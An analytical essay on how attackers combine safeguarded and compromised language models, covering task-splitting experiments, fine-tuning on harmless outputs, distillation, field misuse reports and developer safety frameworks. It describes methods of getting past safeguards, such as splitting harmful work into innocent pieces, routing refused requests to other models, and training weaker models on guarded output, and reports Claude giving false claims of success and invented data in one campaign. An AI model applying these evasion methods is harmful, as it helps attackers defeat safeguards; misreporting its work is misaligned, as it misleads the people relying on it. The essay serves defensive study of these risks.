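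For those tasks, an attacker with an ordinary account did not need a second model, because the target model would do the whole job on request. It refused only after the researchers added their own policy, so the gap that Gemma-4-31B closed was one the study had created. In the essay example, it is as if the tutor wrote essays for anyone who asked until the researchers made a rule against it, and the researchers then measured how far a student could get around that rule.

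The target models' willingness is unsurprising. Hacking competitions are a normal way to learn computer security, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company designed the model's safeguards to reduce misuse while preserving legitimate uses. The added policy is stricter because it instructs the model to judge the help requested and ignore labels such as "training" or "authorized", which are the usual reasons for allowing such an exercise.

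The rule for counting tasks also excludes the cases that would reveal most about real safeguards, because a task never entered C if the provider's safeguards stopped the target model in the raw condition. Opus 4.8 failed 18 of the CyBench tasks and 29 of the BountyBench cases in that condition. The study treats these failures as a lack of ability and doesn't report how many were refusals, though some may have been. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 without safeguards is somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of the company's hacking tests, but performs comparably with safeguards, so the safeguards do suppress some of its ability.

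Russinovich and colleagues give three reasons for the design. First, they need proof that the target model has the ability in question, which they cannot get from a model that its provider has blocked. Second, they need the same policy to apply to the whole task and to each question, because otherwise an assisted success might only show that the target model had not been told to withhold anything. Third, they consider the test conservative because the target model answers under both its provider's safeguards and a stricter policy, which they repeat before and after every question.

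The first two reasons are good ones for anyone outside the companies. The claim that the test is conservative holds for the answers, because the target model gave them under tighter rules than any customer faces, but not for the gap, which would have been zero on these tasks without the policy. The researchers partly acknowledge this, writing that their policy is no substitute for testing each provider's own safeguards.

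The hacking results are therefore good evidence for the mechanism, in which a model refuses a whole task but, under the same policy, answers questions that let a weaker model complete it. The policy told the target model to judge its assistance over the whole conversation, but each question opened a new conversation, so the model could not consider the questions together. The researchers accordingly propose monitoring that reads requests together, among other defences. The results are much weaker evidence of how far attackers can get past the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic actually run, because a classifier trained on attacks might block questions that a written policy allows, or allow questions that the policy would block.

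Developers could run a better version of the test. Anthropic mentions a "helpful only" version of Opus 4.8, which exists during training and has no safeguards. A developer could use such a version to find tasks that the model can do but the released version refuses. Real safeguards would then account for the refusals, so the test would not need an added policy.

### Biology, where the provider's own safeguards refused

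The biology experiment comes closer to this, because GPT-5.5 refused almost all of the researchers' direct requests, with or without the added policy, and its average score on them was about zero. The provider's safeguards were responsible for the gap in this experiment.

On the other hand, no program can check whether a text about biological weapons would work. An expert wrote a scoring guide of 100 points for each part of the test, and a language model, Grok-4.3, marked the answers. Gemma-4-31B was the only compromised model. It answered 40 requests five times each in every condition, with these average scores:

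| Condition | Average score out of 100 | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 62.3 | |
| With software support | 75.3 | 13.0 |
| With software support and a target model | 83.1 | 7.8 |

The total gain is 83.1 − 62.3 = 20.8 points. Software support accounts for 13.0 of these (62.5%) and the target model for 7.8 (37.5%). Comparing only the first and last rows would attribute the whole gain to the target model, more than two and a half times what it contributed. The target model's gain is still unlikely to be chance, since it amounts to about three standard errors even if the five answers to each request count as one. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 led to the same average of 83.1, despite having different safeguards.

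The software support included material from the scoring guide, which the model had not seen when it answered alone. Part of the 13.0 points may come from knowing what the marker was looking for, an advantage a real attacker would not have. This affects the 7.8 points less because the model had the same material in both conditions, although it may also have used the guide to decide what to ask.

The gains from consultation were smallest on the parts of the test where OpenAI's classifiers often blocked the questions. This is encouraging for defenders, and it is the study's only direct evidence about safeguards in real use, but it is a correlation across a few parts of one test. Blocking cannot be the full explanation, because the gains on much the same parts were also small with Grok-4.3, which did not have the same input classifier. The researchers observe that the purpose of questions on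 those parts is more often obvious, and a target model may therefore refuse them without any classifier.

Grok-4.3 was both the marker and one of the two target models, so it may have given higher marks to answers that drew on its own. The equal averages make a large bias of this kind unlikely. A harder problem is that a text can score well by containing the expected elements without showing that anyone could carry it out. Russinovich and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the scores as a measure of answer quality, not of success in a laboratory. They also could not establish what an unrestricted GPT-5.5 would have scored, so the 7.8 points, unlike the eight out of 14, cannot be expressed as a share of a gap.

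## Experiments in which the compromised model is trained on harmless answers

In the experiments described so far, the compromised model gets the target model's answers while it works on the harmful task. It can also be trained on such answers beforehand through *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026), Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on a target model's harmless answers, then gave them harmful tasks to do without the target model's help. Most of the researchers, including Erik Jones, who led the 2024 experiments, work at Anthropic.

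In the essay example, the student spends the autumn asking the tutor about many poems and trains the weaker model on the explanations. In spring, the school sets a poem that the tutor never explained. The weaker model can now write a passable essay without asking the tutor anything or recombining fragments of its answers, because the training has made it better at reading poems.

The researchers used versions of four open-weight models from 2024 that do not refuse requests, and eight tasks related to chemical weapons. The target model in most experiments was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024. The researchers scored the models' written answers, and nobody tried to carry them out.

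### Performance gap recovered

Kaunismaa and colleagues report how much of the distance between the weaker model and the target model the training closes. They call this the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here m is the scoring method, W is the weaker model before fine-tuning, F is the same model after fine-tuning, and S is the strong model without restrictions. Suppose W scores 30, S scores 80 and F scores 50. The gap is 80 − 30 = 50 points, fine-tuning raised the score by 50 − 30 = 20 points, and PGR = 20/50 = 40%. The numerator is the uplift, except that the help came in advance, through training. A PGR of 0% means that fine-tuning did not change the score, a negative PGR means that it lowered the score, and a PGR above 100% means that F scored higher than S.

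The Microsoft study's 57% for Gemma-4-31B with GPT-5.5 is a special case of this measure in which W is 0 and S is 1 for every task counted.

The PGR becomes unstable when the gap between W and S is small. If W scored 78 and S scored 80, a chance difference of one point in F's score would move the PGR by 50 percentage points. The researchers therefore dropped any task on which S did not beat W by more than four standard errors, and averaged the PGR over the remaining tasks.

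The measure also depends on S being fully unrestricted. If bypassing Claude's refusals made its answers worse, m(S) would be too low and the PGR too high.

### What the training achieved

Of the four models trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmless answers, Llama 3.3 70B recovered the largest share of the gap (38.8%) and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, recovered the least (24.7%). As in the other experiments, the weaker model's ability limited how much it gained from the stronger model's help.

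Two controls address gaps in the earlier studies. To test whether extra training alone would help, the researchers trained the same models on answers the models had written themselves. To test whether public material would work as well as Claude's answers, they trained the models on free textbooks. Both controls produced small gains or losses, so Claude's answers contributed something that neither the extra training nor those textbooks supplied. However, the textbooks covered only school to undergraduate level, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude's answers are better than all published material.

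The researchers then varied the training data for Llama 3.3 70B. All the figures use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as S:

| Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first set | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second set | 33.7% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two less related subjects | 7.4% and 16.9% |
| Harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
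| Harmless answers from Claude Opus 4 | 71.1% |

The low figures for less related subjects suggest that Llama did not improve merely by copying Claude's writing style. The answers on those subjects had much the same length and format, so they should have worked about as well if only style mattered. Style may still explain some of the gain, since even unrelated answers helped a little. Further tests showed that the training taught Llama some facts it had lacked and erased others it had known.

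The weak effect of unrelated data is fairly good news for defenders, because a provider would need to restrict only a narrow field to remove most of the benefit to attackers. The restriction would hinder people who work in that field. Stricter classifiers are an imprecise way to impose it. One system with such classifiers refused almost all of the researchers' original harmless questions, yet the researchers still obtained training data from it that worked about as well as data from an unguarded model.

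Harmful training data worked better than harmless data, at 50.9% against 33.7% for the comparable set. The target model's safeguards therefore reduced the benefit by about a third, because they withheld the harmful answers. Using a newer target model more than made up for this, since harmless answers from Opus 4 did 20 points better than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions also differed in that comparison, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole lead, because the two harmless sets from Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by only 5 points.

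Kaunismaa and colleagues used the same weaker model throughout and trained it on answers from successive Anthropic and OpenAI models. The recovered share rose with each release in a family, which is better evidence for the value of a stronger target model than the 2024 comparison of three Claude models from one family. The share also rose with the amount of data, although on some tasks the improvement stopped early.

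The 71.1% is still measured against the older Claude as S, so it does not mean that Llama had nearly caught up with Opus 4. In the invented example, suppose that a newer target model scores 100 and that training on its answers lifts F from 50 to 65. The PGR is 35/50 = 70% against the old model but only 35/70 = 50% against the new one. The PGR also varied widely between tasks, and on one it was about 180%. If all eight tasks count equally, capping that one at 100% would lower the average from 71% to 61%.

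### Can the scores be trusted?

These percentages depend on m, and the researchers tried two versions of it. A *keyword rubric* is a list of terms that a good answer should contain, and the answer is scored by how many appear. In an *anchored comparison*, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the answer point by point with reference answers of known quality and scores it on accuracy. The figures above come from anchored comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, with the same training on the same kind of data, the result is 38.8% with the anchored comparison and 61.5% with the keyword rubric.

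To find out which version to trust, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, insert technical mistakes into good answers, and checked whether each mistake lowered the score. They also paid chemists to compare 120 pairs of answers and say which would be more useful to a novice. As a baseline, they measured how often the chemists preferred the longer answer.

| Check | Keyword rubric | Anchored comparison | Longer answer wins |
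|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes caught | 10.5% | 50.9% | not measured |
| Agreement with experts on the better answer | 75% | 88% | 72% |
| Rank correlation with the strength of the experts' preference | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The rubric agreed with the experts on 75% of pairs, only about four more pairs out of 120 than a rule that picks the longer answer (last column). It did worse than that rule at telling strong preferences from weak ones. It also missed nine out of ten planted mistakes, because a procedure with a wrong quantity still contains the right words.

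In another check, the researchers scored published procedures from a scientific journal as if a model had written them. The procedures scored 40% on the rubric, the same as Llama's attempts, while Claude's attempts scored 82%. The researchers had built the rubric from model-written answers, so it rewarded resemblance to those answers more than correctness. In the anchored comparison, the published procedures ranked first. Kaunismaa and colleagues add that this check probably overstates the weakness of rubrics, because the journal's questions were harder for the models than the chemical weapons tasks. But the same flaw could easily explain part of the 61.5%, since a model trained on Claude's answers picks up Claude's vocabulary.

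Anchored comparison is better but still lenient. It missed about half of the planted mistakes and more than a quarter of the most obvious ones, even though the researchers had left out the subtlest kinds. Repeated judgements of the same pair agreed 76% of the time when comparing Llama with Claude but only 60% when the two answers were close in quality, so small differences are the least reliable. The 88% figure comes from comparing two answers directly, whereas the judge in the main experiments compared each answer with references. The expert study covered four of the eight tasks.

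A model judge cannot match the experts' consensus more closely than the experts match each other. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, checked its judge against three specialists, one of whom was consistently stricter than the other two. *FUSE* therefore claims only that its judge preserves the ordering that the analysis relies on, not that it reproduces the experts' scores.

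A judge that ranks answers correctly but gets the distances between their scores wrong can show that help raises a score, though not how much of the gap it closes. For example, scores of 30, 50 and 80 for W, F and S are in the same order as scores of 30, 40 and 80, but the PGR is 40% in the first case and 20% in the second. The finding that Claude's answers helped and the two controls did not is therefore better supported than the 39% figure.

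The same caution applies to any study of this pattern that scores text instead of completed tasks, including the biology part of the Microsoft study. A text can improve in every way that a judge detects and still contain one error that would ruin the attempt. Russinovich and colleagues used scoring guides meant to measure how useful an answer would be in practice, rather than simply counting keywords, so the 10.5% can't be applied to their results. Any such study could, with little effort, plant known mistakes in some of the answers to measure how many its judge catches.

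### Help collected once and used later

When the compromised model has to consult the target model during a task, the provider can cut off help at each question by refusing to answer, tightening its classifiers or closing the account. Fine-tuning the compromised model on the target model's answers removes this opportunity once the answers have been collected. The attacker can keep using the trained model after losing access to the target model, and can give copies to people who never had an account. A single round of questions can therefore serve any number of people and tasks, and better safeguards on the target model then affect only the collection of new data.

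Requests made to gather training data also reveal less than requests made during a harmful task. When a compromised model asks questions during a task, they all serve that task, so a monitor that reviews them together might be able to infer the goal. Training questions cover a whole field and can be asked before the harmful task exists, so even together they may show only an interest in that field.

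A provider can sometimes detect large-scale collection of its model's answers, even though it cannot tell whether a single query is part of that collection. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation (copying a model by training on its outputs), makes the broader claim that a provider cannot tell distillation queries from legitimate ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so the scale would be hard to see without linking the accounts. Anthropic says the laboratories wanted to improve their own models, not to produce restricted content. It also warned that the resulting models would lack safeguards and could help with weapons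 or cybercrime, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Kaunismaa and colleagues used only a tiny fraction of that volume, so volume is a poor signal of collection aimed at one narrow field.

A provider could instead alter its answers slightly so that a model trained on them learns less, while ordinary users notice little difference. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) examined one such method in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* and found that whether it counts as effective depends on what the evaluator assumes about the attacker's queries, data and way of using the service. They warn that a vague threat model can create a false sense of security.

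Developers could try to make open-weight models resist harmful training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six such defences on four models. In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful after the training than at release, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. The attacks used openly harmful data. Training on harmless answers is probably even harder to resist, because it gives a defence less to react to, but the study did not test this.

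Developers can at least measure the danger before they release a model's parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss still fell short of o3, one of the company's closed models, after researchers fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. But such a result can become outdated even if the released parameters never change. In experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B became more dangerous whenever a better target model supplied the answers it was trained on. They therefore advise developers of open-weight models to account for future target models when testing for uplift.

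In slides for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Kaunismaa and colleagues ask whether the method would work outside chemistry, in a field such as biology, which they consider more dependent on knowledge. They expect that an attacker could get better training data from the target model than they did. As defences, they tentatively suggest that providers could check who their customers are, and that developers of open-weight models could remove dangerous knowledge or plant false facts in its place.

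## Reports of task splitting and model switching in real misuse

Laboratory experiments show that combining models can work, but they don't show whether people do it in practice. Evidence about real misuse comes mainly from AI companies, which investigate accounts on their own services, and from security firms, which study the files attackers leave behind. The full method uses a compromised model to assemble a safeguarded model's answers, but most published cases show only part of it, such as an actor splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces or switching models after a refusal.

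### Splitting a task on one model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed successful intrusions. The attackers' software divided each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

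As far as Anthropic could tell, every instance was Claude, so the campaign resembles the single-model baseline in the 2024 experiments rather than the pairing of two models. It is unclear how much splitting the tasks contributed, because the attackers had also deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Running everything on one company's service exposed them to detection. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, and over the next ten days it traced and banned the accounts. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because its output included false claims of success and occasionally invented data.

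Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later case that comes closer to measuring the effect of splitting. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates its release to 10 September. An Iranian actor used free accounts to develop malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the projects into ordinary-looking programming jobs. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those jobs, so the size of the drop is unknown. The actor used Claude to build and test the tools, not to run live operations.

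Anthropic also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write software for guided weapons. The group spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude. That software remains useful after the ban, as would a model trained on a target model's answers.

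Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, studied misuse from the attackers' side by collecting prompt logs (records of people's exchanges with AI models) from computers running the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was effective, but it lists this as one method among several and does not say how many actors used it. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied.

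Talos's account of its research suggests that many attackers do not yet need to split their tasks, let alone add a second model, because simpler deception still works. Jones and colleagues had left this possibility open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, a news summary that dates the Talos research to 4 August 2026, presents splitting as the main finding, an emphasis that Talos's account does not support.

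The most elaborate example of splitting in the Talos study is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran hacking campaigns unattended over several months. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents with separate roles, none of which had the full objective. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. Talos does not identify the models behind the agents, so the case is evidence of task splitting but not of combining different models.

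### Taking a refused request to another model

Talos also followed a Spanish-speaking operator who was looking for security flaws in small apps that run inside Telegram. The operator's first model refused. After trying for a long time to persuade it, the operator switched to a compromised model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the operator's AI agent copied an app's database containing records of more than 1,300 users.

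This operator replaced one model with another, and Talos does not report that the compromised model used anything the first had produced. This is as if the student in the essay example gave up on the tutor and had the weaker model write the essay alone. If the compromised model needed no help, the safeguarded model provided no uplift, and no improvement to its safeguards would have prevented the result. Talos concludes that safeguards achieved little even when they engaged. In this case they delayed the operator, but only until a capable enough alternative was available.

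One platform switched between models automatically. It gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found that the platform's developer had arranged for another company's model to receive the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer regained access within days and began sending biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this routing, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

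Claude later helped edit documents from the same virus research. Several models may therefore have contributed to one project, but Anthropic does not report that any of them used another's answers. It also does not claim that the researchers intended harm, and it says similar research could lead to better vaccines.

In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu did all the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block such content. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. The company is judging its own safeguards here, but its estimate fits the experiments, in which the weaker models usually achieved little alone.

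People who misuse AI may combine several models for reasons other than getting around refusals. In April 2026, Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real ones within two weeks. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model made profile pictures. Claude handled the deceptive conversations because its instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service. The operator chose each model because it did its task well or cheaply, and none of them had to take over work that another had refused.

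### Safeguarded models as builders

*BOSSAI*, published by the security firm Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes the campaign that most closely matches the full pattern. A lone operator in Taiwan ran twelve AI agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit security flaws. Open-source models from Chinese companies also refused, and their replies included lectures on the law. The operator then switched to locally run models whose refusals had been removed. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including thefts of medical and personal data.

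Safeguarded models did some of the work in this campaign, and compromised models did what the safeguarded ones had refused. This division differed from the one that made pairing effective in the experiments, because finding and exploiting flaws is both the harmful part of an attack and the hard part. The weaker, compromised models therefore had to do the hard part themselves. Acronis reports that they were less effective, short of computing power and prone to mistakes, which made more work for the operator. Some agents skipped promising targets, including a military base in Honduras, because they classified them as outside their assignment.

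The breaches show that this arrangement can cause real harm, but not how much of the harm depended on the commercial models. An attacker can also get useful infrastructure from public tools or a hired programmer. To measure how much the commercial models added, someone would have to repeat the campaign with the compromised models alone.

Acronis's account of persistent refusals also contrasts with Talos's finding that safeguards gave little protection. The two firms studied different people, tasks and models, and Talos did report that several models required proof of authorisation. A second model is more appealing when the first one refuses often, so the operator in Taiwan had a reason to use compromised models, while most of the people in Talos's logs apparently did not.

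In two of Anthropic's cases, an actor used Claude to build software and then connected a different model to it. One actor, probably a consultant in Mali, built the state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran local models on the customer's premises, so Anthropic's ban on the account stopped development but did not shut down the platform. In the other case, a China-based actor connected software for planning electronic warfare to a model on an internal network.

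In both cases, the local model worked with software that Claude had helped write. Anthropic does not say that Claude's refusals led to the use of a local model, and a security agency may well prefer one for secrecy. Claude also did much of the objectionable work itself, such as helping to remove a legal check on surveillance in Mali. These cases show a safeguarded model's output remaining in use beyond its provider's control, but they do not show a compromised model assembling harmless fragments.

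By far the largest reported transfers of answers between models were for training. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which it accuses of using Claude's reasoning to train the Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. A version of Qwen 3.6 was among the compromised models in the Microsoft experiments. Anthropic says the purpose was to improve Alibaba's models, not to obtain restricted content. It also says that, in its own research, such training helped a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Kaunismaa and colleagues found only modest gains from less related material, though they used far less data. Anthropic gives no figures for its finding, so it is hard to tell whether the two results conflict.

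Russinovich and colleagues also cite a post on X by Pliny the Liberator, who tests AI safeguards by attacking them, but this is an unverified claim. The other main cases document the pattern to the following extent:

| Case | Task split to look harmless | More than one model | Compromised model assembling a safeguarded model's answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Yes | Only Claude visible | Not documented | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
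| Iranian malware developer | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | Tools built and tested |
| Weapons group in Yemen | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | One test firing, apparently a failure |
| Hephaestus | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | A series of break-ins |
| Telegram app attacker | Not documented | Yes | Not documented | At least one database copied |
| Biology platform | Not documented | Yes | Not documented | Research continued after the first bans |
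| Surveillance platform in Mali | Not documented | Yes | Partly: local models used software built with Claude | Platform in use |
| BOSSAI | Work divided by role | Yes | Partly: commercial models built infrastructure for a campaign that compromised models carried out | Confirmed breaches and data theft |

### How much depends on the user

Talos concludes that an actor's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. One operator with little understanding of programming had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model supplied the basic tool before it began to object, and the operator then had to argue with it over every repair. Another actor knew the bulk-email business well but left the programming to AI, which spent much of its time fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.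 Skilled users, by contrast, built what Talos calls highly effective platforms for breaking into systems.

This resembles the finding from the 2026 experiments that the compromised model's skill limits what it gains from a stronger model. But Talos judged actors' skill from the same records that showed their results, so those who achieved more would also have looked more skilled.

Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its examples is a lone French-speaking activist who gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. This is compatible with Talos's conclusion, because AI can make all attackers more capable and still leave large differences between them. Anthropic compares today's attackers with the teams such work would have needed a year earlier, while Talos compares today's attackers with each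 other.

Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. Combining models is a form of orchestration, and the compromised model handled it in the Microsoft experiments. If attackers can also leave this work to a model, their own skill will matter less than it did in the Talos logs.

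### Why field reports do not give a rate

An AI company sees the requests sent to its own models and usually little else. Anthropic acknowledged this in its report on GTG-1002, and its later cases have the same gap. For example, when a man in Bangladesh had Claude write 1,500 descriptions of pictures for fake news stories, Anthropic could only suppose that he took them to another company's image generator. A "not documented" entry for recombination in the table is therefore only weak evidence that none took place.

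Talos and Acronis had a better chance of seeing the whole pattern because they worked from files on attackers' own computers, which can show the use of several models. Talos found someone replacing one model with another, but it describes nobody feeding one model's harmless answers to another. This suggests that few attackers needed to do so by mid-2026, though the evidence is thin. Talos chose its examples to cover a wide range of misuse, and it recovered no conversations for at least one actor.

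The files also come disproportionately from careless people. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed them online by accident. The accounts Anthropic banned are also a selective sample, because its automated safeguards or investigators had to detect them first. Someone who asks a safeguarded model only harmless questions and does the rest of the work on a private computer is unlikely to appear in either collection.

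Publication adds another selection. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report are not typical misuse but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The following invented figures show how far detection and publication together could distort the picture:

| Actors (invented figures) | Split their tasks | Did not | Share that split |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who misuse the models | 300 | 700 | 30% |
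| Caught | 15 | 280 | 5% |
| Described in a public report | 6 | 4 | 60% |

In this example, investigators catch 5% of the actors who split their tasks and 40% of those who don't, then publish mostly the unusual cases. A company that counted its banned accounts would wrongly conclude that splitting is rare, while a reader of its reports would wrongly think that most attackers do it.

The reports also don't measure uplift in the experiments' sense, which is the gain over using a compromised model alone. Anthropic uses the word for the speed, scale and depth that AI adds to an operation compared with no AI at all.

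## What developers' safety evaluations test, and what a single-model test leaves out

Reports of real misuse arrive only after a model is released. Before then, the large developers rely on their own tests, and each publishes a framework that explains which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to bad results. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks do not mention testing whether a model can be misused together with another model, and neither do OpenAI's rules for measuring capabilities and judging safeguards. The frameworks set general rules, so a company could still run such a test and report it in a particular model's system card. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could also run one.

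### What the three frameworks ask for

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), the company publishes a risk report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. For known kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its products will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Pairing falls within that goal, because someone who asks a model harmless questions is using the product. The evidence Anthropic expects is narrower, because it concerns resistance to jailbreaks, which harmless questions do not need. It consists of restrictions on the model's behaviour, or quick detection of people who break the usage policy, with a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably get around these measures.

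Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nothing restrained it. The company tests models with supporting software, extra computing time and other aids to assess the systems that people will probably build with them. A second model could count as one of these aids, but Google DeepMind does not list it.

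OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate everything an attacker could get out of that model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, stresses monitoring and containing models during training, which is a different problem from misuse by customers who combine models.

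The frameworks also differ in the baseline for a model's help and in how they treat other companies' models:

| Framework | Baseline for judging a model's help | Role of other companies' models | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For new kinds of weapon, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | A comparison with competitors, if Anthropic relies on it to justify going ahead | The regular report, or a significantly more capable model of its own |
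| Google DeepMind | For misuse, a world without generative AI | A possible reason to judge the added risk lower | Mainly new capabilities in its own models |
| OpenAI | For biology and chemistry, the tools of 2021 | Part of the existing risk, if they have crossed a danger threshold | Mainly a new or changed release of its own |

Some clauses allow for other reasons to retest a model. OpenAI promises to watch for new ways of drawing out a model's capabilities, and Google DeepMind promises to consider incidents after release. But no company lists the release of another developer's open-weight model as a reason to retest its own.

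### Why passing both tests does not bound the pair

A refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model refuses. A dangerous-capability score measures how well the model performs a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, once its refusals are removed or bypassed. Developers use the capability score to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards, and the refusal rate as part of the evidence that the safeguards work.

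As an example of that evidence, Google DeepMind says that a model's refusal rate and its resistance to jailbreaks may together imply that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards. This inference is reasonable for people who ask for the harmful result. In the essay example, though, the student never asks the tutor for an essay. A tutor that refuses every request for an essay and answers every question about poems has a perfect refusal rate, regardless of how often the pair succeeds.

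The capability score is more useful. If a model cannot complete a task even without refusals, one might expect that its harmless answers won't enable a weaker model to complete it. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* uses similar reasoning. It treats a version of the company's o3 model without refusals as an approximate upper bound on what an attacker could achieve by jailbreaking or by splitting a harmful request into safe ones, and cites Jones and colleagues on the splitting method.

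This bound can fail if the compromised model is better than the target model at some part of the task. Suppose that a passing essay requires an understanding of the poem and a style that a teacher would accept as a student's. With invented success rates for each part, and assuming that the parts are independent, we multiply:

| Who does the work (invented figures) | Understanding | Style | Passing essay |
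|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor without its rule | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Weaker model | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Each does what it does better | 90% | 90% | 81% |

A tester who treats any success rate under 50% as safe would pass both models. The tutor would also pass a test of refusals, because it refuses to write essays. Yet the two models together succeed 80% of the time.

In general, if the target model completes part i with probability pᵢ and the compromised model with probability qᵢ, the target model alone succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … and the pair with max(p₁, q₁) × max(p₂, q₂) × …. If the target model is at least as good at every part, the two probabilities are equal, and the target model's own score is an upper bound on the pair's, provided that both get the same time and number of attempts. Jones and colleagues point out that models can differ in more than general ability, for example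 in tools, information or specialisation. A small model trained for one narrow field could therefore outperform the target model in that field.

Even when the bound holds, it may offer little reassurance. If a model scores above the danger threshold, the bound still allows the pair to be as dangerous as the unrestricted model. The developer's case for release then rests on the safeguards, and the refusal rate doesn't cover harmless questions.

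### Marginal risk depends on what else exists

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what is already available. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work by Bommasani and colleagues and by Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that developers should assess this instead of a model's absolute risk. Let V(E) be the highest success rate that an attacker can reach with the set E of available models. The marginal risk of releasing model m is then

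V(E and m) − V(E)

Take the essay figures used earlier, in which the tutor alone produces no passing essays, the weaker model alone passes 5% of the time and the two together 40%, and assume that the student can write nothing unaided. The result depends on which model comes out first:

| Order of release | Added by the tutor | Added by the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor first | 0 points | 40 points |
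| Weaker model first | 35 points | 5 points |

The models are the same in both rows. A developer who tests the tutor before the weaker model exists will correctly measure its marginal risk as zero. After the weaker model's release, withdrawing the tutor would reduce the success rate by 35 points, although the tutor has not changed. A safety result for a single model therefore needs a date and a list of the other models available at the time.

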